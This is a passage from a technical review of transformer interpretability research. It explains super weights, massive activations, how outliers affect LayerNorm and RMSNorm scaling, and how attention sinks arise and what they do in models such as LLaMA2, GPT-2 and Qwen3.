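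Without the super weight, LLaMA-7B shifts probability toward common words and punctuation. "The" becomes about twice as likely, a period five times as likely, and a comma ten times as likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the top prediction of the model without the super weight is "the", at 9.0%.

In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight is an output weight of a neuron that was also identified from the gating channel. The weight is in row 2533 and column 7890 of the layer 2 down-projection. Row 2533 corresponds to one of the two dimensions with massive activations, and column 7890 corresponds to one of the two main neurons that *Massive Activation Gating Channel* identified.

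*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the damage in five models using published weight coordinates. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised WikiText perplexity from 13.1 to 47,951. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight made perplexity infinite. Accuracy can understate the damage. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

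In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages tested, so these positions are a property of the model rather than the text.

Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights in five other models, including LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, and nothing changed. They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal. But they chose the weights by size instead of by activation spikes, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing very large weights can be nearly harmless. Owen and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.2-1B collapses when its massive activations are set to zero, so the two largest weights are probably not the ones that create them. The largest entries of column 1417 in layer 2 would be better candidates. Gemma-2-9B depends little on its massive activations, so removing even the right weight might have little effect.

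### Cancellation in the last layers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that late blocks remove massive activations by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign to the same dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of layer 31 does this, and it has the same kind of exceptionally large matrices $S_k$ as the MLP that created the massive activations.

A late block can cancel massive activations with fixed weights because a token that has them has nearly the same normalized hidden state in every text. The block can therefore learn to add roughly −2,557 and +1,507 each time. In Qwen3-14B, the cancelling block is the last layer's attention block rather than an MLP, and for the first token it is again a fixed linear map.

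The block that cancels a massive activation probably doesn't cancel it exactly. RMSNorm removes most of the variation in the activation's size from the block's input, so the block probably writes about the same amount each time and leaves a remainder when the size varies.

Wang et al. explain the sudden drop by negative eigenvalues. Suppose a block's effect on the token is close to multiplication by a matrix *A*, and the massive activations lie along an eigenvector *v* with eigenvalue λ. Adding the block's output to the stream gives

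$$v + Av = (1+\lambda)\,v$$

An eigenvalue of −1 removes the vector completely, and −0.9 leaves a tenth of it.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that massive activations form again on the first token in the last two layers, but does not explain why. Some of these may be updates that cancel the earlier massive activations. In a block's output, such an update looks like a new massive activation, even though it removes the old one from the residual stream. Plotting the signed values in the residual stream before and after each block's output is added would distinguish the two cases.

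## What outliers do to LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Every block between the layer that creates a massive activation and the layer that cancels it normalizes the residual stream before using it. Normalization divides all of a token's coordinates by the same number. A large value in one coordinate increases that number, so the block receives smaller values in all the others.

### The arithmetic of a large value

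Take a token in a pre-LN model with RMSNorm and 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA2-7B, and set every gain to 1. Two coordinates hold 2,500 and 1,500, and the other 4,094 have a typical size of 0.5. The root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2500^2+1500^2+4094\cdot 0.5^2}{4096}}\approx 45.6$$

| Value in the residual stream | What the block receives | What it receives with both outliers at zero |
|---|---|---|
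| 2,500 | 54.9 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 32.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

With the two outliers present, normalization reduces an ordinary value of 0.2 to 0.004. Without them, the root mean square is only 0.5, and the same value becomes 0.4, about 90 times as large. Zeroing two coordinates therefore changes all 4,096 coordinates of the block's input.

In general, let $A^2$ be the sum of the squares of the removed values and $S$ the sum of the squares of all the others. Removing the outliers multiplies every other normalized value by

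$$\sqrt{1+\frac{A^2}{S}}$$

The effect depends on the outliers' share of the vector's squared length. The next table applies the formula to a 768-dimensional vector with one outlier, where the other 767 values have size 1.

| Outlier | Outlier after RMSNorm | Ordinary value of 1 after RMSNorm | Growth of the others when the outlier is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 0.98 | 1.02 times |
| 20 | 16.2 | 0.81 | 1.23 times |
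| 50 | 24.2 | 0.48 | 2.06 times |
| 200 | 27.4 | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 1,000 | 27.7 | 0.03 | 36 times |

An outlier of 20 stands out clearly, but removing it enlarges the other coordinates by only 23%. The second column levels off because a normalized value has a ceiling:

$$\frac{|x_j|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}=\sqrt d\,\frac{|x_j|}{\lVert x\rVert}\le\sqrt d$$

The squares of the normalized values add up to *d*, so none can exceed √*d* in magnitude, which is 27.7 for 768 dimensions and 64 for 4,096. If a vector has several outliers, they can't all reach this limit.

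Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, which uses RMSNorm, and Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm, a few massive activations almost entirely determine the normalization denominator and push the ordinary values toward zero. Because the massive activations keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, different tokens that have them reach the next block as nearly the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the cosine similarity between such tokens approaches 1 after the block that creates the massive activations.

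Near the ceiling, further growth has little effect. If both outliers in the first example double, the block still receives about 55 and 33, and the 0.004 becomes 0.002. McClendon and colleagues note that in pre-LN models generally, a coordinate can become very large without much changing what the next block computes. Doubling a massive activation may therefore have almost no effect, even though zeroing it may cause a collapse.

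As an outlier grows, the block's input keeps getting less sensitive to other changes in the stream, because the derivative of the normalization contains a factor of about 1/RMS. If an earlier block adds 0.1 to an ordinary coordinate of the example token, the normalized value changes by 0.002, compared with 0.2 without the outliers. The same factor weakens the gradients that pass back through the normalization during training.

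### What subtracting the mean changes

With LayerNorm, the two outliers in the first example also raise the mean by 4,000/4,096, or about 0.98, which is larger than an ordinary value. If the ordinary values average zero, LayerNorm turns the 0.2 into (0.2 − 0.98)/45.5, or about −0.017, and makes nearly all the other ordinary values negative. Zeroing the outliers removes both this shift and the large denominator, so the value goes from −0.017 to 0.4.

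The mean shifts less if the outliers have opposite signs, as in LLaMA2-7B. Values of 2,500 and −1,500 would move it by 0.24. For the outlier of 20 among 768 dimensions, the shift is 0.03, and removing the outlier enlarges the other values by about 23%, as it does with RMSNorm. The maximum for one coordinate, √(*d* − 1), is also almost the same as with RMSNorm.

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same shrinking effect for LayerNorm and RMSNorm and tests it in video generation models. Erasing massive activations at selected tokens strengthened later updates to the residual stream, and amplifying the activations weakened those updates.

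### Removing a value but keeping the factor

To separate the two effects of zero-ablation, the loss of the value and the rescaling of everything else, researchers can set the outlier to zero but divide by the number that the intact vector would have given. If $x'$ is the vector with its outliers at zero, the two versions are

$$\text{ordinary: }\frac{x'}{\mathrm{RMS}(x')}\qquad\qquad\text{fixed factor: }\frac{x'}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

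With LayerNorm, one can also hold the mean fixed. Any damage that disappears when the normalization factor is fixed came from rescaling, and the rest came from losing the value itself.

Researchers first used this control on attention heads and neurons, where the rescaling is usually mild. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), zeroing one head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia-160m can shorten the residual stream by around 5%, so normalization enlarges everything else by about the same amount. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) holds the normalization factor constant when computing gradients, because enlarging the other components partly makes up for the missing one and hides its importance.

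*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applied the control to whole runs of GPT-2 small. Some heads in this model act as backups, contributing more when the heads that normally do a task are removed. The researchers recorded every LayerNorm denominator in the intact model and reused these values after removing the heads. The backups kept 81% of their extra contribution, so rescaling accounts for only about a fifth of it.

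Some neurons have most of their effect by changing how much the final LayerNorm rescales the hidden state. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which write mainly to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. They mean-ablated six of these neurons, once normally and once with the final LayerNorm's denominator fixed, and compared them with 100 random neurons. With the denominator fixed, ablating some of the six had only a small part of its normal effect on the loss. These neurons make the hidden state vector longer, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the logits and the prediction becomes less confident.

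A later experiment supports this account. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the top three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium. Removing them lowered the entropy of the predictions by over 3%, while the loss changed by 0.1%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, removing them had no effect on either.

### The control applied to massive activations

Su, Sun and colleagues ran the fixed-factor control on massive activations in two hybrid models where one in three layers uses full attention. At the input of each full-attention layer, they removed the four largest coordinates of the first token. The table gives the average accuracy on four tasks that require the model to find or recall a fact.

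| Intervention | 340M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 47.1 |
| Zero, ordinary normalization | 4.5 | 28.9 |
| Zero, original factor | 15.2 | 22.3 |
| Coordinate's mean over the prompt | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Four random coordinates at zero | 29.3 | 47.1 |

Keeping the original factor prevents a little under half of the damage in the smaller model but makes the damage worse in the larger one. Su, Sun and colleagues conclude that normalization changes the effects of deletion but that rescaling does not explain the whole loss.

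Results on individual tasks are uneven. On SWDE, which asks for facts from web pages, the smaller model scores 30.5% when intact, 2.3% after ordinary zeroing and 29.7% after zeroing with the original normalization factor kept, so rescaling explains nearly all of its loss. The larger model scores 53.1%, 41.4% and 19.5% under the same three conditions, so keeping the original factor makes its loss worse. Each task appears to have had only 128 examples, so the scores are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain opposite effects this large.

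A likely reason is that the control also creates an unusual input. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, RMSNorm normally returns a vector of length 64. After ordinary zeroing, the length is still 64, but the vector points in a new direction. With the factor fixed, the remaining values have a combined length of about 0.7, so the block receives almost nothing from that token. For an outlier of 20 among 768 dimensions, the fixed factor would leave a vector with about 80% of its usual length, so the control suits mild outliers better than massive ones.

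The control also fixed the normalization factor only at each edited point. Later normalizations computed their factors from the altered stream, so their rescaling may still cause some of the damage in the fixed-factor row. The reverse experiment, which keeps the outliers at their normalized values and enlarges only the other coordinates, would be a useful addition.

Replacing the coordinates with their means protected LLaMA2 but not these models. However, Su, Sun and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the prompt, most of which have ordinary values, so their replacement was much smaller than the original value. The replacement in LLaMA2 was as large as the original.

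They also looked for a control that matched the deletion in size. In 4,096 cases per model, they searched the same token for four other coordinates whose removal would move the vector about as far, and found none. The four largest remaining coordinates typically had only 7% of the outliers' combined length in the smaller model and 17% in the larger one, so no choice of four ordinary coordinates can serve as a fair comparison.

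### How gain and bias create or mute an outlier

The gain and bias act after the division, so their effect on an outlier depends on where the result goes.

In BERT, a post-LN model, LayerNorm's output goes back into the residual stream, so a large gain or bias can produce an outlier there. Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether BERT got its outliers from the input instead. They zeroed the weights for the outlier dimensions in the embeddings and in the LayerNorm that follows them, but the unusual values still appeared in later layers.

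An outlier that a LayerNorm creates in this way shrinks the other coordinates only at the next LayerNorm, which includes the outlier when it computes the mean and variance. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed an outlier's gain and bias, they also removed this shrinkage. If the outlier was about 20 times the typical value, zeroing it would make the other coordinates about 23% larger after the next LayerNorm. The increase would not compound across layers, because each LayerNorm restores the standard size. Repeating the ablation on BERT with the normalization factor held fixed would show how much of the damage this increase explains.

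In a pre-LN model, the gain and bias affect only the copy of the stream that a block reads. They can enlarge values in the stream itself only indirectly, through what the block then writes. In the final normalization, however, the gain and bias can create outliers in the output that goes straight to the unembedding matrix, as Macocco and colleagues found in several decoders.

A small gain can also shrink an outlier before it reaches the block. With a gain of 0.01 on that coordinate, the 54.9 in the first example becomes 0.55. The other coordinates remain as small as before because the outlier has already enlarged the denominator.

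Massive activations seem to behave differently. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that when a token's large values reach the normalization before attention, the gains mostly amplify coordinates that already dominate.

### Residual sinks and the rescaling hypothesis

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that many outliers serve mainly to rescale the other coordinates. They define "residual sinks" as a few fixed dimensions that are large on most tokens. In their view, a residual sink contributes little directly but shrinks the other coordinates by enlarging RMSNorm's denominator. They call this "outlier-driven rescaling" and propose that attention sinks do something similar in the softmax.

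They found residual sinks in four large open models. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimensions 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000 on the first token, and dimension 1423 is also large on most other tokens. So one dimension can hold both a massive activation and a persistent outlier, which did not happen in the two LLaMA2 models. Qwen3-Next has no massive activations (its largest value is 38.5), but dimension 1572 still stands out on all tokens.

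Qiu and colleagues also report that GPT-OSS has residual sinks but no massive activations, whereas Chen and colleagues measured a peak of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b. The results may conflict because Qiu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all layers, which would make a peak confined to a few layers look smaller.

The hypothesis depends on the gain. Without one, RMSNorm always returns a vector of the same length, and an outlier can only take a larger share of it. If the outlier's own gain is close to zero, the total length shrinks as the outlier grows. Let *r* be the outlier's share of the length of the vector *h*, so that *r* = |$h_j$|/‖*h*‖, and let the outlier's gain be at most ε times the largest gain $g_{\max}$. Qiu and colleagues prove that

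$$\mathrm{RMS}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big)\le g_{\max}\sqrt{1-r^2+\epsilon^2r^2}$$

With ε = 0.004 and a largest gain of 1, the limit is 0.87 for *r* = 0.5, 0.44 for *r* = 0.9 and 0.14 for *r* = 0.99. A model could therefore change a single coordinate to pass a token to a block at full strength or at a seventh of it.

The gains of trained models fit this account. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, dimension 304 was the residual sink. In every layer, its gain differed from the typical value of about 1, and the lowest was 0.004. With 2,048 dimensions, a normalized value in this model can't exceed about 45, so at the lowest gain the block receives at most 0.18 from the outlier, however large it becomes. When the researchers added a learned factor for each dimension before the normalization, one factor grew to 7.19, while the gain applied to the same dimension after the normalization was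 0.06.

Qiu and colleagues found further evidence by limiting the outliers during training. They trained two-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and cut off residual values above a threshold. Training failed at thresholds of 10 and 100, and a threshold of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. With gated attention, which reduces attention sinks and massive activations and leaves mainly residual sinks, training succeeded even at a threshold of 10, and the loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960.

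The failures are therefore weak evidence about residual sinks, and the researchers attribute most of the instability to attention. The remaining evidence is a loss difference of 0.003, or 0.3% in perplexity, without repeated runs to show how much the loss varies by chance. As with zero-ablation, clipping a value removes both its direct contribution and its effect on the denominator, so the experiment can't separate the two.

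A learned gate added after each normalization reduced residual sinks about as much with one number per token as with one number per dimension, and the per-token gate performed close to the baseline. An outlier acting through the normalization's denominator also rescales each token by a single number, so this result is what we would expect if the outliers had been used for rescaling. The per-dimension gate also lowered the loss, but it can scale each dimension separately, which an outlier cannot do.

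### Objections to the hypothesis

Qiu's talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, describes outliers as "essential mechanisms for high-dimensional rescaling". But gated models reached a slightly lower loss with much smaller outliers, so outliers are only one way to provide the rescaling, even if the rescaling itself is essential.

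Whether rescaling through normalization is essential is also uncertain. Qiu and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately, and the loss rose by 0.259, equivalent to 30% higher perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues made a similar change to a seven-billion-parameter model, which reached a perplexity of 10.0, compared with 10.1 for the ordinary model. However, they trained the ordinary model at a learning rate about 14 times lower than Qiu and colleagues' baseline, and Qiu and colleagues' altered model converged only at a low learning rate. Normalization may therefore matter mainly for fast training.

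Another difficulty for the hypothesis is that residual sinks look much the same on all inputs, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that they don't carry information about the text. If the outlier's share of the vector's length never changed, it would shrink every token equally, and the model could get the same result by lowering the gains on the other dimensions. The hypothesis holds only if that share varies from token to token in a useful way, which Qiu and colleagues do not measure.

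A constant outlier could also be useful because it preserves differences in scale between tokens, which normalization normally removes. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is always 1,000, and the others have a typical size of 0.5 on one token and 1 on another. RMSNorm divides by about 15.6 for both tokens, so the block receives typical values of about 0.03 for the first and 0.06 for the second. Without the outlier, RMSNorm would bring both to 1.

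Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why training needs rescaling. They also did not run the fixed-factor control, which zeroes a residual sink while keeping the original denominator. Their hypothesis predicts that this should do almost no harm if the sink's gain is close to zero, because the block hardly receives the sink's value. Ordinary zeroing should do much more harm. Su, Sun and colleagues found large losses even with the factor fixed, but they tested massive activations on the first token, not dimensions that are large on most tokens.

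## Massive activations and attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that over 95% of the activation outliers in LLaMA2-7B were on tokens that also attracted unusually large amounts of attention. Normalization links the two, because it turns a token with a few huge values into nearly the same vector in every text.

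### From a large value to a constant key

In the earlier example of a token with massive activations of 2,500 and 1,500, RMSNorm turns these two values into about 55 and 33 and shrinks the others to about 0.011. An attention head then multiplies the result by its key matrix. If the large values are in dimensions *a* and *b*, the token's key is

$$k_s \approx 55\,W_K^{(a)} + 33\,W_K^{(b)}$$

where $W_K^{(a)}$ and $W_K^{(b)}$ are the rows of the key matrix for those dimensions. These rows are weights, so they are the same for every text. The ordinary coordinates, which hold whatever is specific to this text, have a combined length of only 0.7, compared with 64 for the whole vector. If the key matrix treats all directions about equally, they change the key by roughly 1%.

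This constancy depends on the size of the activations. If their values were 250 and 150, the block would still receive about 55 and 33 in the two large coordinates, but the ordinary coordinates would have a combined length of 7 and would change the key by about 11%.

The token's value vector is nearly constant for the same reason. Keys and values come from different matrices, so a token can have a long key and a short value. An and colleagues observed this combination in most heads and layers of LLaMA2-7B.

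A constant key attracts attention only if the queries of other tokens point in a similar direction. In layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, An and colleagues traced the high attention scores mainly to entries 58 and 122 of the query and key vectors, where the two align. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations typically vary in only one or two dimensions. They also found that in some heads, which they call "sink heads", the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to ordinary keys. In other heads they don't, and attention depends on the content of the tokens. The researchers illustrate this difference with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane. This can distort distances, so the plots are weaker evidence than the attention scores would be.

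Because LLaMA's rotary embeddings also affect the scores, a sink's score can still depend on how far away the attending token is.

### One softmax row

The next table shows an invented head that looks for a particular kind of word. Each value vector has only one number. In the first case nothing matches, and the first token acts as a sink. The second case has the same scores but no sink. In the third, the sink is back and "cat" matches, so its score rises from −1 to 6.

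| Token | Value | Score | Weight with sink | Weight without sink | Weight if "cat" matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.1 | 2 | 0.915 | | 0.018 |
| "the" | 3 | −2 | 0.017 | 0.197 | 0.000 |
| "cat" | 5 | −1 | 0.046 | 0.535 | 0.981 |
| "sat" | −2 | −3 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 0.000 |
| "down" | 4 | −2 | 0.017 | 0.197 | 0.000 |
| **Head output** | | | **0.42** | **3.90** | **4.91** |

Softmax weights must sum to one, so without the sink, the head adds 3.90 to the update even though there is no match. The sink reduces this to 0.42. The head can still respond to a real match, since a high score for "cat" easily outweighs the sink.

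The output of any head with a sink *s* splits into two parts:

$$\sum_j p_j v_j = p_s v_s + (1-p_s)\sum_{j\neq s}\tilde p_j v_j$$

Here $p_s$ is the sink's share of attention, and $\tilde p_j$ are the weights the other tokens would have without the sink. In the first case in the table, this gives 0.915 × 0.1 + 0.085 × 3.90 = 0.42. A sink thus adds a multiple of its own value and scales down the other tokens' contributions.

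Longer texts require a larger gap between the scores. If *n* ordinary tokens have equal scores and the sink's score is higher by *g*, its share is

$$p_s=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-g}}$$

If the sink's attention logit is 4 higher than each ordinary token's, the sink receives 85% of the attention when there are ten ordinary tokens but only 5% when there are 1,000. To receive 90% with 1,000 ordinary tokens, its logit must be about 9.1 higher.

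### Attention in LLaMA2 before and after the activations

Sun and colleagues compared attention across the layers of LLaMA2-7B on a multiple-choice prompt about machine learning. They averaged the pre-softmax attention scores across all heads in each layer. From layer 3 on, just after the massive activations appear, most attention goes to the two tokens that have them, unlike in earlier layers.

The scores after that point resemble those in the invented row. Pairs of ordinary tokens mostly have negative scores, while a token with massive activations has a slightly positive score as a key. Because of this difference, the softmax gives that token a large share of the attention.

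Attention sinks also form at the tokens that have massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them, and it receives most of the attention. In LLaMA2-70B, they appear in the output of layer 9. On a copyright notice containing the year 2024, both the first word and the token "2" had massive activations, and both attracted attention in layers 10, 40 and 60. A special role for the first position would not explain the sink at "2".

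Sun and colleagues then split the attention output of each token *k* in the same way as above, except that they allowed for several sinks. If *C* is the set of tokens with massive activations, the output is

$$\sum_{i\in C}p_i^{(k)}v_i+\sum_{i\notin C}p_i^{(k)}v_i$$

For "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", *C* contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical for all the tokens they examined, and the differences between tokens came from the second sum. They repeated the analysis on four other short prompts, in layers 3, 15 and 30, and found that the first sum was much the same for every prompt within a layer. They conclude that the model uses the tokens in *C* to add an implicit bias term to the attention output.

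This comparison uses plots for a handful of short prompts in one model, and it doesn't show how much the bias term matters. If the sink's value vector is short, the first sum can be constant and still contribute little, and the sink's main effect may be to shrink the second sum.

### The circuit in GPT-2

LLaMA has no bias in its queries, so its query matrix must give ordinary tokens a shared direction. GPT-2 has a learned query bias that can do this directly. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced how the bias produces a sink. With $q_i = x_iW_Q+b_Q$ and $k_j=x_jW_K+b_K$, the score before scaling is

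$$q_i\cdot k_j=(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)+b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K)+q_i\cdot b_K$$

The last term is the same for every candidate *j*, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle term depends only on the token receiving attention, so it raises or lowers that token's score equally for all attending tokens. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 11 this term is far larger for the first token than for later tokens.

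Three components make it large: the query bias $b_Q$, the first layer's MLP, and the key matrix. The MLP turns the first position vector into a signal with extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447, and the key matrix's weights for those dimensions line up strongly with the query bias. The first position's key therefore points in roughly the same direction as the bias, whereas the keys from other positions tend to point slightly away from it.

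The earlier interventions on position and word identity showed that the signal comes from the first position vector. The remaining interventions test the rest of the circuit. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured attention from the last 20 of 40 tokens. If each of these tokens attended equally to every token it could see, the first token would receive an average share of 0.034. The last column shows how much of the first token's attention above this baseline remains after each intervention.

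| Intervention | Attention to the first token | Remaining excess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 41% |
| Skip all MLP blocks | 0.283 | 47% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 12% |
| Zero the key weights for dimensions 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 | 63% |

Skipping every MLP or removing every position vector changes almost everything the model computes, so the results are hard to attribute to the sink circuit. Zeroing the query bias or a few key weights is more precise, but neither change removes the sink, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute.

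They also argue that sinks must form differently in other models. Many models without a query bias have strong sinks, and earlier studies found sinks in transformers without MLP blocks and in others without position encodings. So no single component of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary in general. A fix that changes one component in a trained model may fail in another architecture, and a model trained without that component may form a sink another way.

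The argument relies on which models have sinks, because Ran-Milo and colleagues intervened only on GPT-2 and did not identify the circuits in the other models. These circuits may also share a more general step, such as a common direction in the queries, and differ only in which weights provide it.

### An idle setting for heads

The oldest of the main explanations, which *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits to a 2023 study by Xiao and colleagues, is that sinks let a head do nothing. A head has to distribute its attention even when a query has no good match, and an early token that all later tokens can see is a convenient place to put it.

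Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When there is no apostrophe, the head attends to the first token. That token's value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that sinks are necessary, based on tasks in which a model has to react only when a trigger is present. The intuition is that a softmax head always outputs a weighted average of values, so its output can be close to zero only if the values cancel or most of the weight is on a value near zero. A sink with a short value vector makes the second case possible in every text.

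Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret sinks as an implicit gate that raises or lowers individual heads' contributions depending on the input. They also found that sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens. On this interpretation, the sink would help these heads ignore the rest of a long text.

If heads rely on sinks in this way, removing the sinks should hurt performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that complete removal consistently lowered performance, while moderately weakening the sinks improved it. The improvement suggests that some heads in those models are idle more often than is useful.

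The need for sinks may also depend on the type of model. Masked diffusion language models fill in a text over several rounds and can attend in both directions. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, their sinks shift, appear and vanish from one round to the next, and masking the strongest ones during generation causes only small losses. Such models may have other ways to limit unwanted attention, or later rounds may correct the errors that masking causes.

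### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues study how sinks affect the whole network. Each attention block mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. Over many layers, too much mixing can make the vectors of different tokens increasingly similar, and a small change to one token can spread to all the others. Sinks reduce this mixing because attention to a sink brings in very little information from the rest of the text.

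If a sink takes 90% of a head's attention, all other tokens share the remaining 10%, a tenth of the weight they would have without the sink. A change that has to pass through three attention blocks in a row, each with such a sink, keeps only about 0.1³, or 0.1%, of its usual effect by that route. This rough calculation ignores changes in the attention scores.

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues made a small change to a prompt for Gemma 7B and measured how much it affected the other tokens' vectors, with and without the start-of-text token. The effect was larger without the token. This fits the hypothesis, but Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 7B also predicts text much worse without that token, and changes might spread more widely in a malfunctioning model for other reasons. Keeping the token and blocking attention to it in selected heads would be a more targeted test.

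The hypothesis also predicts that deeper models need stronger sinks, because they mix information more times. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rises from about 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But the larger models also have many more heads. If more of these are specialized heads that rarely find a match, the idle-setting explanation predicts the same trend.

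The two explanations are compatible, since the idle setting describes what one head does for one token and the brake describes the combined effect of many heads doing so. They make different predictions for a head that finds a match. Under the idle-setting explanation, the head would not need to attend to the sink. Under the brake explanation, attending to the sink could still be useful if the information the head found would cause too much mixing.

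### A scaling factor that depends on context

An and colleagues considered three possible roles for outliers: adding a fixed bias to the attention output, adding a bias that depends on context, or scaling the output by a factor that depends on context. They favour the third. In the formula for a head with a sink, this factor is $1-p_s$, where $p_s$ is the share of attention on the sink. Attention to the outlier tokens in LLaMA2-7B ranged from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, so the factor would range from 0.8 down to 0.05.

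The short value vectors of these tokens support the same conclusion. If $v_s$ is close to zero, the sink adds little to the output and mainly scales the other tokens' contributions. The paper's most direct evidence comes from training GPT-2 models with modified attention, where outliers were absent only in the designs that allowed such scaling.

This account seems to conflict with the implicit bias that Sun and colleagues found, since $p_s v_s$ can't be constant if $p_s$ varies widely and $v_s$ is not close to zero. Both results can hold if most of the variation is between heads and each head gives its sinks a fairly steady share of attention for most tokens, or if $v_s$ is so short that the variation in $p_s v_s$ is hard to see in a plot.

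Two tests on a trained model could separate the sink's role as a bias from its role in scaling. The first would set the sink's value vector to zero and leave the attention weights unchanged, which removes the bias but preserves the scaling. The second would fix the sink's share of attention at its average for each head, which preserves the average bias but removes the scaling that depends on context. If An and colleagues are right, the second change should do much more damage.

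They also propose an explanation for why the outliers grow so large. A sink can receive nearly all the attention only if the scores have a wide range, as the example with 1,000 tokens shows. Normalization limits that range, so earlier MLPs compensate by producing huge activations. The arithmetic of RMSNorm supports only part of this explanation. Growth from 250 to 2,500 barely changes the large normalized values, so it can't widen the range of scores much, though it does make the key more constant. A model can also widen the range by enlarging its query and key weights, which act after normalization.

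### Whether sinks need massive activations

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes attention sinks as a downstream consequence of massive activations because the sinks consistently appear in the layers after the activations begin. In its main example, the activations emerge in layer 7 and the sink is visible in layer 8. This order is consistent with the activations affecting the keys, and the keys affecting attention, but an early change in the first token could also cause both the activations and the sink.

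An and colleagues report attention outliers in all layers of LLaMA2-7B, which complicates the timing because this would include layers 1 and 2, before the massive activations appear. However, they summed the attention each token receives from the whole text. This favours the first token even without a sink, since every later token can attend to it.

The experiment on GPT-2's key weights tests the causal link more directly. It leaves the massive activations in the residual stream but removes their direct contribution to the keys. Without that contribution, 63% of the sink's excess attention remains. But the massive activations still increase LayerNorm's denominator, which shrinks the first token's other coordinates, so removing the activations altogether could have a different effect.

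Ran-Milo and colleagues also report that transplanting the first position's MLP-processed signal to another position moves the sink there. The signal includes hundreds of smaller values along with the three massive ones, so this experiment doesn't show that the massive values alone are enough to move the sink.

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, setting the gating channel to strongly negative values appears to prevent massive activations. This lowered the first token's share of attention from about 89% to 46%. Part of that 46% may come from the short inputs, since in a text of ten tokens, attention spread evenly would give the first token an average of 29%. The massive activations seem to strengthen the sink in this model, but it is unclear how much of the sink remains without them.

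In the best-known interventions on LLaMA2, Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero, and the model's performance collapsed. They measured perplexity and accuracy but not attention, so the results do not show why. The heads may have lost their sink, the sink's constant contribution may have disappeared, or normalization may have enlarged the token's other coordinates. Owen and colleagues found that the same kind of zeroing did almost no harm in GPT-2. Either its sink mostly survived or this small model can do without one.

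Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with different normalization and showed that a network can also learn sinks without massive activations. In a model that has both, one could set the massive activations to zero, measure attention to the first token, and then restore the original attention weights. If performance recovered, the loss of the sink would explain the damage. Otherwise, the model must depend on the activations for something else, such as the constant values that the sink adds.

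## Models trained without outliers

LLaMA2-7B collapses without its massive activations, but its other weights developed alongside them. A model that never formed such values might predict text just as well. Several groups have trained such models by changing attention, normalization or the optimizer. These changes can remove a function that the outliers served, or they can let something else perform it, such as a learned parameter or a gate. If something else performs it, an equally good model shows that the outliers were unnecessary, but the function may still be needed.

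### A learned key and value for each head

Sun and colleagues suspected that models use massive activations to add a constant to attention outputs, so they built a constant into GPT-2. Each head received a learned key *k′* and a learned value *v′* that belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

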